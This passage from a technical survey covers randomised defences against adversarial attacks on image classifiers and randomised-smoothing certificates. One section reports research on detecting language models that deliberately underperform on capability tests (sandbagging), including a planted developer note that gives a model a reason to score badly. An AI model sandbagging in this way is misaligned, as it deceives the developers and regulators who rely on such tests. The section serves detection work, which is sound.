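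Dziedzic and Krishnan later attacked the same defence with PGD, averaging ten gradients at each step. Its accuracy was about 10% lower than under ordinary PGD, and averaging more gradients made little further difference. Part of the reported robustness therefore came from noisy gradients, but much of it remained. Noise layers combined with adversarial training also did better than adversarial training alone against PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks that averaged over the noise.

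An attacker can sometimes avoid having to sample the noise. In *May the Noise be with you*, Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023) considered defences that add Gaussian noise only to the first layer. They approximated how that noise spreads through the later layers to get a mean and variance for each class score, and from these derived a formula for the average loss. A single full-size step along the gradient of that formula made an MNIST network with noise of 0.6 almost as vulnerable as an undefended one.

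### Randomly dropped activations

Stochastic activation pruning sets some activations to zero at random. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, designed it for networks that are already trained. In each layer the system makes r draws with replacement, and the chance of picking an activation at each draw is proportional to its size. It keeps every activation that it picks at least once, so activation j survives with probability

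qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)^r, where pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|.

The system divides each surviving activation by its probability of survival, qⱼ, to make up for the runs in which it drops out. Suppose a layer has activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and r is 4. The largest survives 87% of the time and the smallest 34% of the time. When the smallest survives, the next layer receives 2.9 instead of 1, so its average over many runs is still 1. The system averages the network's outputs over several runs.

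Dhillon and colleagues found that ordinary dropout, a training technique that drops activations with equal probability whatever their size, gave little protection as a defence. They suspect that training with dropout makes the network invariant to it, the same problem that Gao and colleagues found with input transformations. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes defensive dropout, a variant whose dropout rate can differ between training and use.

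*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* concluded in 2018 that activation pruning added no robustness, but its test contained an error. Carlini, a co-author of that paper, and Dhillon, the defence's lead designer, corrected the error in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). Carlini's version of the defence did not average its outputs over several runs. To keep the normal accuracy of about 83% without averaging, he had to double the number of draws per layer, which pruned fewer activations and made the defence weaker than the published one.

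With the error fixed and outputs averaged over 100 runs, the 2018 attack reached its chosen wrong label less than half the time on CIFAR-10, even after more than 10,000 steps with a budget of about 8/255. Adversarial examples computed on the unpruned network succeeded 70% of the time, which suggested an obfuscated gradient. Dhillon and Carlini therefore used BPDA, with the unpruned network on the backward pass, and reduced the defence's accuracy to 0.1%.

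The plain network works well as a substitute here because the rescaling keeps the average of each activation unchanged. Its noise-free gradient approximates the one an attacker would get by averaging over very many random draws. Dhillon and Carlini warn that such substitutes often weaken an attack. They also note that the mistake was found only because both teams had released their code.

### Perturbed weights

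In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value, and the system draws a new set of weights for each run. *Adv-BNN* (2018) combined this with adversarial training. Its network learns a mean and a spread for every weight, and the system averages the predictions over several draws. The paper reported better robustness than either adversarial training alone or random self-ensemble.

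The original attack used one draw of the weights per step. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) averaged the gradient over several draws and repeated the test on STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes. Its attacks took 150 steps, and more steps did not make them stronger. The table gives accuracy for two L-infinity budgets. The ordinary network has no random weights, so averaging does not apply to it.

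| Network | No attack | Budget 0.035, one draw per step | Budget 0.035, averaged | Budget 0.07, one draw per step | Budget 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 53.9% | 30.6% | n/a | 10.8% | n/a |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on averaged attacks | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Averaging removed Adv-BNN's lead over the ordinary network at the smaller budget and reversed it at the larger one. Training on the stronger attack restored a small lead, which Zimmermann thinks may reflect the choice of training settings.

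There is a theoretical argument that random weights should do better than this. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) considers infinitely wide networks that fit their data perfectly. Each individual network is vulnerable, but for every set of weights there is another with the same loss whose gradient points the opposite way, so the gradients cancel on average. An attacker who averages them would then have no gradient to follow. The result holds only in the limit and only for gradient-based attacks. Zimmermann's averaged gradients were useful, so the cancellation was at best partial in the network he tested.

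Networks also tolerate little noise in their weights. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gave no protection, while 0.02 reduced a network trained without noise to guessing. Training with noise let them raise the standard deviation to 0.07, which made the network somewhat more robust but less accurate on ordinary inputs. Adding noise to the activations worked much better. They explain that activations can tolerate more noise because they vary more than weights and are about ten times as numerous.

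Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh compared input noise with three methods that perturb the weights of a large ImageNet classifier in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. To their surprise, the simplest method, noise on the input alone, did best. They computed the attacks on the undefended network, so the ranking applies to attackers who ignore the defence.

### Noise during training only

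Some developers add noise while training a network and then switch it off, so that the finished model always gives the same answer to the same input. Arous and colleagues train with noise in the first layer and report robustness similar to that from adversarial training. They also report that more noise increases robustness but reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. They tested small networks against PGD and the one-step attack.

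A similar proposal shows why that evidence may be too narrow. In *Output Randomization*, Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) add noise to the network's final scores during training. On CIFAR-10, their network kept 88.07% accuracy under PGD with the usual loss, compared with 47.95% for an adversarially trained one. When they ran PGD with a different loss, the gap between the scores of the correct class and its closest rival, their network's accuracy fell to 0.0%. They think the first attack gets stuck at a local maximum. Training with very large noise also pushes the correct class's score far above the rest, which may leave the usual loss too flat to guide the attack.

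Combining the noise with adversarial training gave 82.03% accuracy against an attack using the usual loss and 42.09% against an attack using the other loss. Adversarial training alone gave 47.95% and 48.61%, so adding the noise lowered accuracy by about six points when each network faced the attack that was stronger against it.

### Noise in the scores a service returns

A black-box attacker has no gradient to compute, but can estimate one if the service returns a score for each class. The attacker brightens one pixel by a small amount h, darkens it by the same amount, and compares the scores:

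gᵢ = [ S(x + h·eᵢ) − S(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h.

Here S is the score the attacker wants to raise and eᵢ is a change to pixel i alone. Repeating this finite-difference estimate for every pixel gives the whole gradient, and the attack then proceeds much like PGD.

Noise is easier to justify here because the attacker relies on tiny differences between scores and an ordinary user does not. Suppose the service adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s = 0.01 to every score. If the model gives "cat" 0.90 and "dog" 0.05, the noise will almost never reverse their order. If the scores are 0.51 and 0.49, it will reverse them about 8% of the time, but the user had little reason to trust such a close result.

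If the attacker uses h = 0.0001, the value in Park and colleagues' experiments, and the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of brightness, the two scores differ by 0.0001. The noise in each score is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.01, or about 0.014. This is about 141 times the difference the attacker is trying to measure.

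The attacker can send each of the two pictures k times and average the answers, which reduces the noise in each average to s/√k.

| Queries per picture (k) | Noise in the difference | Chance of getting the direction right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 50.3% |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 52.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 76.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.00005 | 97.7% |

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries without noise. With 80,000 repeats of each query it takes about 490 million, which any service would notice. But the attacker can take a larger step. With h = 0.01 the difference between the scores is 0.01, and eight repeats give the same 97.7%, so the gradient takes about 49,000 queries. For a given step, the number of repeats needed grows with the square of the noise, so doubling s quadruples the number of queries but never makes the estimate impossible.

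A larger step measures the slope over a longer stretch, so it misses finer detail. When Park and colleagues tried larger steps, the attack improved only slightly against the noise and became much weaker against the undefended model.

In Park and colleagues' main experiments on ImageNet, the success rate of an attack called QL, which changes all pixels in random directions, fell from 100% without noise to 73% with noise of 0.01 and 2% with noise of 0.1. For another attack, BAND, the figures were 92%, 58% and 7%. They also let attackers average the answers to repeated queries, but only doubled the query limit. This is a mild test, because an attacker who spends all the extra queries on repeats reduces the noise by just 29%.

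The result also depended on how the attack used its estimates. ZOO, which works pixel by pixel, failed with its usual update rule even when it averaged. When it used Newton's method instead, averaging let it break the defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10. That test used noise with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest level that stopped Newton's method without averaging. Noise that large would make the service too inaccurate to be useful, because even a model that gave the right answer among ten classes a probability of 1 would give it the highest noisy score only about a third of the time.

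Park and colleagues argue that averaging cannot fully remove the error, because these attacks use the logarithm of the score, and the logarithm of a noisy number is wrong on average. But the size of that bias depends on the variance of the noise. An attacker who averages k scores before taking the logarithm divides the variance by k and removes most of the bias.

Some services return only a label, which is all the Boundary attack needs. It starts from a badly distorted picture that the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, checking the label each time. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested the attack against noise layers and found that only about 20% of the starting pictures were still misclassified when its main part began, and that 25,000 steps failed to defeat the defence. They estimate that testing each step several times would partly solve this problem for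 the attacker, but would multiply the already large number of queries by a few times.

Adding noise to a model's answers does not protect against an attacker who prepares an adversarial image on a copy of the model and submits only the finished image. It is therefore most useful where copies are hard to obtain and the service limits or charges for queries.

### Weight noise as a check on capability tests

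Adding noise to a language model's weights is also useful for testing what the model can do. Developers and governments use capability tests to judge whether a model is dangerous, but a model could deliberately do badly on them (sandbagging). Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that noise should make an honest model perform worse, but might disrupt a sandbagging model's deliberate underperformance before it destroys the model's ability.

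They added Gaussian noise to the model's weights, raising the standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and ran the capability test at each level. They repeated the sweep with five sets of random numbers. They measured improvement as the ratio φ = m/b, where b is the score without noise and m is the best score of any noisy version. The tester needs permission to alter the weights but does not need to read them.

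To make models underperform, Tice and colleagues told some to answer badly and used others trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. In a further test, they told Mistral Large to do its best on school mathematics, but it came across a developer's note according to which it would not be deployed if it scored too well. In the comparison version of the note, it would not be deployed if it scored badly.

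| Model and test | Source of the underperformance | Ratio, normal | Ratio, underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek 7B, school mathematics | Password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The underperforming version had the higher ratio in every pairing tested. A simple classifier given only the ratio identified sandbagging with 96.2% accuracy on models left out of its training. The margin was sometimes narrow, though. The highest ratio for a normal model was 1.14, close to the 1.18 for Llama-3-8B in the table. Some increase is expected even from an honest model, because m is the best of about 500 noisy scores and one of them will probably be high by chance.

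Noise can raise the ratio sharply without restoring hidden knowledge. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 implies a starting score below 10%, since no score can exceed 100%. Random guessing on questions with four options would give 25%, so noise that only stopped the model from choosing wrong answers would also have produced a large rise. Such a rise still exposes the sandbagging, because an honest model does not score far below chance. The mathematics results are better evidence of recovered ability, as guessing seldom produces the right number. The Mistral Large figures come from a single measurement for each version of the note.

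The main alternative is to fine-tune the model on correct answers and see whether its score jumps. That can work with a small set of good examples, but someone has to write them for each subject, whereas weight noise needs no examples. Tice and colleagues also suspect that fine-tuning changes a model too superficially to undo sandbagging that developed during its original training, and hope that noise spread across all the weights would affect it. Their test cases relied on instructions, passwords and a planted note, so they don't show whether noise works better than fine-tuning on that kind of sandbagging.

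## Randomised smoothing: how noise yields a guarantee

Randomised smoothing gives a robust accuracy figure that does not depend on any attack, unlike the figures in the previous sections. Like random self-ensemble, it combines the answers from many noisy runs, but it adds noise only to the pixels and counts labels instead of adding up probabilities. This makes the vote simple enough to analyse mathematically and obtain a certificate, which is a proof that no change smaller than a stated size alters the result.

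The method starts from an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier g as the one that returns the class f most often gives to noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + n) = c ),

where n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. If f labels 80% of the noisy copies "cat", 15% "dog" and 5% "fox", g returns "cat", whatever f makes of the clean picture. These probabilities depend only on f, x and σ, so g itself is not random. Chance enters because a real system has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies.

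### From differential privacy to a tight bound

An attacker who changes x to x′ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy pictures that f receives. If the noise is large compared with the change, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and most noisy pictures could have come from either. Any classifier that receives only the noisy picture must therefore give each answer about as often on one cloud as on the other.

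Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) show in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* that a change of L2 size a moves the probability of any given answer by at most 2Φ(a/2σ) − 1, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For σ = 0.5 and a = 0.5, that is 38 percentage points. The bound holds even for a system that classifies a single noisy copy and takes no vote. Their CIFAR-10 network was right more than 82% of the time without an attack and had a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against L2 changes of 0.5.

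The first guarantee for a large ImageNet network came from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a database without exposing anyone in it. It adds randomness to a computation so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of results. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated a picture as the database and its pixels as the records. For a random scoring function A, any two pictures x and x′ within the budget, and any set S of possible outputs, differential privacy requires

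P( A(x) ∈ S ) ≤ k · P( A(x′) ∈ S ) + δ,

where k is a little above 1 and δ a little above 0. The attacker can therefore divide the average score of the top class by roughly k at most, and multiply a rival's by roughly k at most. The top class is safe if

top score > k² · (best rival's score) + (1 + k) · δ.

With k = 1.65 and δ = 0.01, average scores of 0.8 and 0.2 pass the test, because the right-hand side is 0.57. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 fail, because the right-hand side rises to 0.84.

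PixelDP, the system Lecuyer and colleagues built, can add the noise to the pixels or after an early layer of the network. If the noise comes after a layer, the developer must limit how much the layers before it can amplify a change. The layers after the noise need no such limit, because any further computation on a differentially private result is still differentially private. The method therefore worked on a network of any design.

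The guarantee was valid, but the certified radius was much smaller than it needed to be. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proved a larger radius by comparing the two clouds with Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius that can be proved from the vote alone. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and f gives one class to 99% of the noisy copies and a second class to the other 1%. The differential privacy argument, with the standard formula for Gaussian noise, certifies a radius of about 0.28. The formula of Li and colleagues gives about 0.95, and that of Cohen and colleagues gives 1.16.

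### The theorem and why it holds

Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common class, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every picture within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. It takes a share of the normal distribution and returns the point below which that share lies. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The radius therefore grows with the noise level and with the margin of the vote. With only two classes, pB = 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

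The proof works out the worst f that is consistent with the vote. In a simple example with two classes, "cat" and "dog", f labels 99% of the noisy copies of x "cat".

1. Fix a change of size a that turns x into x′. The task is to find the smallest share of the noisy copies of x′ that f could label "cat".
2. Imagine an opponent who may design f freely, as long as "cat" still covers 99% of the cloud around x. The opponent wants "cat" to cover as little as possible of the cloud around x′. The best plan is to assign "cat" first to the pictures that are least likely under x′ compared with x, and to continue until the 99% is used up. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about the best way to tell two distributions apart.
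3. For two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, that ratio of likelihoods depends only on how far a picture lies in the direction from x to x′, and it rises steadily in that direction. The opponent's classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the change, with "cat" on the side of x. To cover 99% of the cloud around x, the boundary must lie 2.33σ beyond x.
4. Moving the centre of the cloud by a towards the boundary leaves a distance of 2.33σ − a. The share of "cat" labels is now Φ(2.33 − a/σ), which stays above one half as long as a is less than 2.33σ.

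With σ = 0.5, "cat" keeps at least 90.8% of the vote after a change of size 0.5 and at least 62.8% after a change of size 1.0. At size 1.16, the two classes could tie.

The argument assumes nothing about f, which may be a network of any size or may itself be random. Nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone, because the flat-boundary classifier fits both values and changes its answer just beyond R. If f is linear, g is identical to f and R is the exact distance to the boundary. A neural network's boundaries are curved, so the true safe distance around a picture may be larger than R, but finding it would take more information about the network.

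Other certification methods use such information. Some track the range of possible values through the network layer by layer and give guarantees with no element of chance. In 2019 none of them could handle a network large enough for ImageNet, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) still describes them as scaling poorly to large models.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues certify a picture in four steps.

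1. Choose the candidate. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common class.
2. Draw n new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many f assigns to the candidate. The copies have to be new because a class that won the first round partly by luck would look too strong if the same copies also served as the estimate.
3. Compute a lower bound on pA by the Clopper–Pearson method. The bound is the value of pA at which a count this high or higher would occur with probability α, usually 0.001. The true pA is below the bound in at most 0.1% of cases.
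4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate with the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the candidate wins about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes. The lower bound is then 0.99, and the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. A candidate with 50,400 votes has a lower bound of 0.499, and the system abstains.

The last step sets pB to 1 − pA, as if every other vote went to a single class. This keeps the guarantee valid but sometimes makes it weaker than necessary. For example, if the top class on ImageNet has 45% of the vote and none of the other 999 classes has more than 10%, the general formula would give a radius of 0.29 at σ = 0.5, but this algorithm abstains.

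The table gives the radius for several lower bounds. The last row shows the largest radius the algorithm can certify with 100,000 copies, however robust the classifier is.

| Lower bound on pA | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 1.55 | 3.09 |
| 0.99993 (all 100,000 copies agree) | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

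The limit exists because even a unanimous vote cannot rule out a small chance of a different answer. If all n copies agree, the lower bound on that answer's probability is α^(1/n), which approaches 1 slowly as n grows. The largest possible radius is about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies, 3.8σ with 100,000 and 4.3σ with a million. A developer who wants a much larger radius has to add more noise.

A system in use can often return only a label, without the radius, which takes far fewer copies. It runs f on perhaps 100 copies and tests whether the top class's lead over the second could be due to chance. If all 100 votes go to two classes, the leader needs at least 67 at α = 0.001, or the system abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' system abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot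 change the class that g returns, but may be able to bring the top two classes so close that the system abstains.

The guarantee assumes that the noise is Gaussian. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) shows that tampering with the random number generator can produce false certificates.

### Teaching the base classifier to tolerate noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier recognises noisy pictures, and ordinary classifiers do not. An ImageNet picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 colour values, and noise with σ = 0.5 moves it by an L2 distance of about 194, more than 100 times the radius in the worked example. Noisy pictures are therefore very different from the ones the classifier learned from. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed a standard ImageNet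 classifier without any other change. The smoothed classifier was right only 12% of the time with no attack, and they could certify only 4% of the pictures at a radius of 0.5.

Lecuyer and Cohen both used the simplest remedy, which is to train the classifier on pictures with the same noise that smoothing adds in use. Li and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss whenever the network's prediction for a noisy copy differed from its prediction for the clean picture. Later methods include training on adversarial examples computed against the smoothed classifier. All these methods require a new training run, usually one for each noise level.

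Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier alone. The system adds the noise, passes each copy through a separate network that removes it, and gives the result to the existing classifier. For the theorem, the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier:

f(x + n) = classifier( denoiser(x + n) ).

This method resembles purification, but the denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, not the attacker's changes. If it does this badly, the votes split among more classes and the system certifies a smaller radius or abstains, but the guarantee remains valid.

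Salman and colleagues compared two ways of training the denoiser. The first minimises the squared difference between the denoised picture and the original. The second, which they call the stability objective, trains the denoiser to produce pictures that the classifier labels the same way as the originals. The second kind of denoiser produces pictures with artefacts that look worse to people, but it gave better certificates because the vote depends only on the labels.

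Training with the stability objective normally requires gradients from the classifier. Customers of a commercial service don't have these, so Salman and colleagues also trained denoisers using substitute classifiers. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, the share of pictures they could certify rose from 4% to 33% with full access to the classifier and to 31% with substitutes. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% by training the classifier itself on noisy pictures.

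They also tried the method on image services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, using 100 ImageNet pictures with 100 noisy copies each. The denoisers improved the certificates for all four. Each copy is a paid query, which kept the number small and limited the radius that could be certified. At 99.9% confidence, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most 1.5σ, or about 0.37 at the noise level they used.

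### Diffusion models as denoisers

Denoisers improved greatly once diffusion models became available. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier, without training either.

The only adjustment concerns the scale of the noise. A diffusion model expects pictures of the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · n, as in DiffPure, while smoothing produces x + σn. Multiplying the smoothed picture by √α makes the two match, provided that

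σ² = (1 − α) / α.

The system looks up the noising step at which α satisfies this equation and runs the diffusion model's denoiser from that step. For σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's brightness scale, α is 0.8.

DiffPure removes noise over many steps, but Carlini and colleagues run the model once and use its first estimate of the clean picture, which is blurry but mostly faithful. Using many steps adds fresh noise between them, which destroys information about the original, and the detail the model generates to replace it may belong to another class. A single run also takes far less computation, which matters because one certificate can require up to 100,000 runs. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise notes that additional denoising steps add noise and make the votes more variable.

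The harm seems to come from the fresh noise, not the number of steps. When Carlini and colleagues used a sampler that adds no noise between its 18 steps, a small CIFAR-10 classifier recognised 53.8% of heavily noised pictures (σ = 1.0), compared with 35.8% after one-step denoising. A larger classifier improved only from 50.8% to 54.0%. The sampler runs the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy.

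They also investigated why a diffusion model does better than a denoiser built for the purpose. One difference is that the diffusion model learns from many noise levels. They trained one model only on noise of 0.5 and another on the full range, then tested both at 0.5. The classifier recognised 60.1% of the pictures denoised by the specialised model and 72.3% of those denoised by the general one.

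Part of the overall gain comes from the classifier. The one used for the main CIFAR-10 results had already been trained on a much larger collection of photographs, and with it the system certified 63.0% of pictures at a radius of 0.5. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone, it certified 55.7%. Fine-tuning that classifier on denoised pictures raised the share to 63.8%, so the extra data was not essential. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) develops this idea by training the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes, which raised the share of MNIST digits certified at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

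### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test pictures that the system labels correctly and certifies to at least r. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy against any L2 attack of that size, apart from the 0.1% chance of error in each certificate. An L2 change of 1.0 can alter 100 colour values by 25 brightness levels each, or 1,000 values by 8. These radii are small compared with the attacks in the earlier sections, since an attacker who may shift every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels can change it by an L2 distance of 1.74.

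The first table shows certified accuracy in per cent, using figures that Carlini and colleagues collected. For each radius, it gives each method's best result across noise levels. A dash means they list no figure.

| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (Lecuyer) | 16.0 | – | – | 22.0 | 2.0 | – |
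| Training on noise (Cohen) | 49.0 | 37.0 | 19.0 | 61.0 | 43.0 | 22.0 |
| Best later method with special training | 57.0 | 44.6 | 30.4 | 74.9 | 63.4 | 39.8 |
| Denoised smoothing (Salman) | 33.0 | 14.0 | – | 56.0 | 41.0 | 19.0 |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 32.1 |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned | – | – | – | 79.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 |

Diffusion denoisers certify clearly more images than specially trained systems at small radii, but fewer at large ones. At a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues' system certified 13.1% of images, compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained system. They suspect that when the noise is very heavy, the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original image.

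No single system achieves a whole row of this table, because a developer must choose σ before deploying the system. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues' figure of 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 comes from σ = 0.25, which certifies nothing at a radius of 1.0. With σ = 1.0, the system can certify some pictures at a radius of 3.0, but its accuracy falls to 50.0% at a radius of 0.5 and is only 60.0% without an attack.

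The best noise level also differs from picture to picture, so it would help to choose σ separately for each one. But an attacker might alter a picture so that the system chooses a different σ, and the original theorem assumes that σ is the same everywhere. Sun, Mao and Vechev proved that σ need only stay the same within the certified radius. Their system uses one smoothed classifier to choose the noise level by vote, and a second, using that noise level, to choose the label by vote. Each vote has its own certified radius, and the smaller of the two applies to the result. If the choice of σ is certified to 0.8 and the label to 1.2, the result is certified to 0.8. The chances of error in the two votes add up, so each vote is allowed half of the permitted 0.1%.

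The next table gives their ImageNet results from December 2025, among the most recent available. All the systems use diffusion denoisers. Multiscale is an earlier method by Jeong and Shin that also adapts the noise to the picture.

| System | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
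| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing (Sun) | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise that their system beats Multiscale at most radii. But a fixed noise level of 0.5 does slightly better than their system at every listed radius up to 1.5, even though they fine-tuned their own classifier and not the fixed-noise one. Their system's advantage is that it certifies some pictures at a radius of 2.0, where the fixed level certifies none. A developer who cares only about radii up to 1.5 would do better with the simpler fixed-noise system.

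The case for adaptive noise is stronger on CIFAR-10 at large radii. At a radius of 2.0, dual smoothing certified 6.65% of images, compared with 5.31% for Multiscale, 4.89% for a fixed σ of 1.0 and 0% for the lower fixed levels. At a radius of 0.5, however, it certified 45.27%, less than the 49.46% for a fixed σ of 0.5.

### The cost of a certificate

Certifying a picture takes thousands of runs of the classifier, compared with one run for ordinary labelling. Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each picture on a graphics card of the time, which took 15 seconds per picture for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set would take about two months, so they certified a sample of 500.

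Diffusion denoisers need so much computation that they have offset much of the later progress in hardware. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processed 825 noisy copies a second on a data-centre processor, or about two minutes for a certificate that uses 100,000 copies. Sun and colleagues reduced the number of copies to 10,000. With that number, on a high-end consumer card, standard smoothing took 14.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, Multiscale 20.21 seconds on average and dual smoothing 22.58 seconds.

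A developer who only wants to know how robust a system is can run this computation once, on a set of test pictures, but a service that has to attach a certificate to every answer must run it each time. Predicting the label alone takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies of each picture, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet system took 0.15 seconds per picture and was right 65% of the time.

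## How a smoothing certificate can mislead or fall short

A smoothing certificate guarantees that small changes to a picture will not alter the system's answer, but not that the answer is right. A classifier that calls a dog a cat on 99% of the noisy copies gets the same certified radius as one that is right on 99% of them. Researchers account for this in tests by counting only correct answers, but the user of a working system usually doesn't know which answers are correct.

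The guarantee stops at the certified radius, and the risk rises quickly beyond it. According to Dahiya and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues found an adversarial example on ImageNet 17% of the time when the change could be up to 1.5 times the certified radius, and 53% of the time when it could be up to twice the radius. The radius can also help an attacker. In 2023 Cullen and colleagues used it to skip the region where no adversarial examples exist, and their attack succeeded more often than earlier ones.

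### More noise costs accuracy

A large certified radius needs a lot of noise, which hides the object in the picture and lowers accuracy. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, measured certified accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives the results at each radius, in per cent.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
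|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 88.0 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 83.6 | 74.6 | 60.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 70.6 | 61.8 | 50.2 | 33.8 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 | 51.6 | 44.8 | 37.8 | 27.8 | 18.2 | 11.0 |

Raising the noise level σ from 0.12 to 1.0 lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by 36 percentage points, but lets the system certify 11% of pictures at a radius of 2.0. At a radius of 1.5, the system certifies only four more pictures out of 500 with σ = 1.0 than with σ = 0.5.

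Training can shift the balance between accuracy and robustness. With σ = 1.0, another network, trained to resist larger changes, certified 16.8% of pictures at a radius of 2.0 but classified only 37.2% of unaltered pictures correctly.

### What an L2 radius means for each pixel

Many attacks in the earlier sections could change every colour value in a picture by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. An L2 certificate covers such an attack only if its radius is large enough. If a picture has d colour values and the attacker changes each by t, the L2 size of the change is t√d. An L2 radius of R therefore guarantees safety against changes of up to

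t = R / √d

to every value at once.

An ImageNet picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker changes every value by the same amount, a certified L2 radius of 1 covers a change of up to 1/√150,528 of the brightness range, which is about 1/388, or 0.66/255. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole levels, so the smallest change an attacker could make to every value is 1/255, which has an L2 size of 1.52 and falls outside the radius.

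The next table shows the same calculation for three kinds of picture. The last column gives the lowest noise level that could certify a budget of 8 levels with 100,000 copies if every copy gets the same label.

| Picture | Colour values | Change to every value covered by a radius of 1 | Radius needed to cover 8 levels | Lowest possible σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 9.1 levels | 0.88 | 0.23 |
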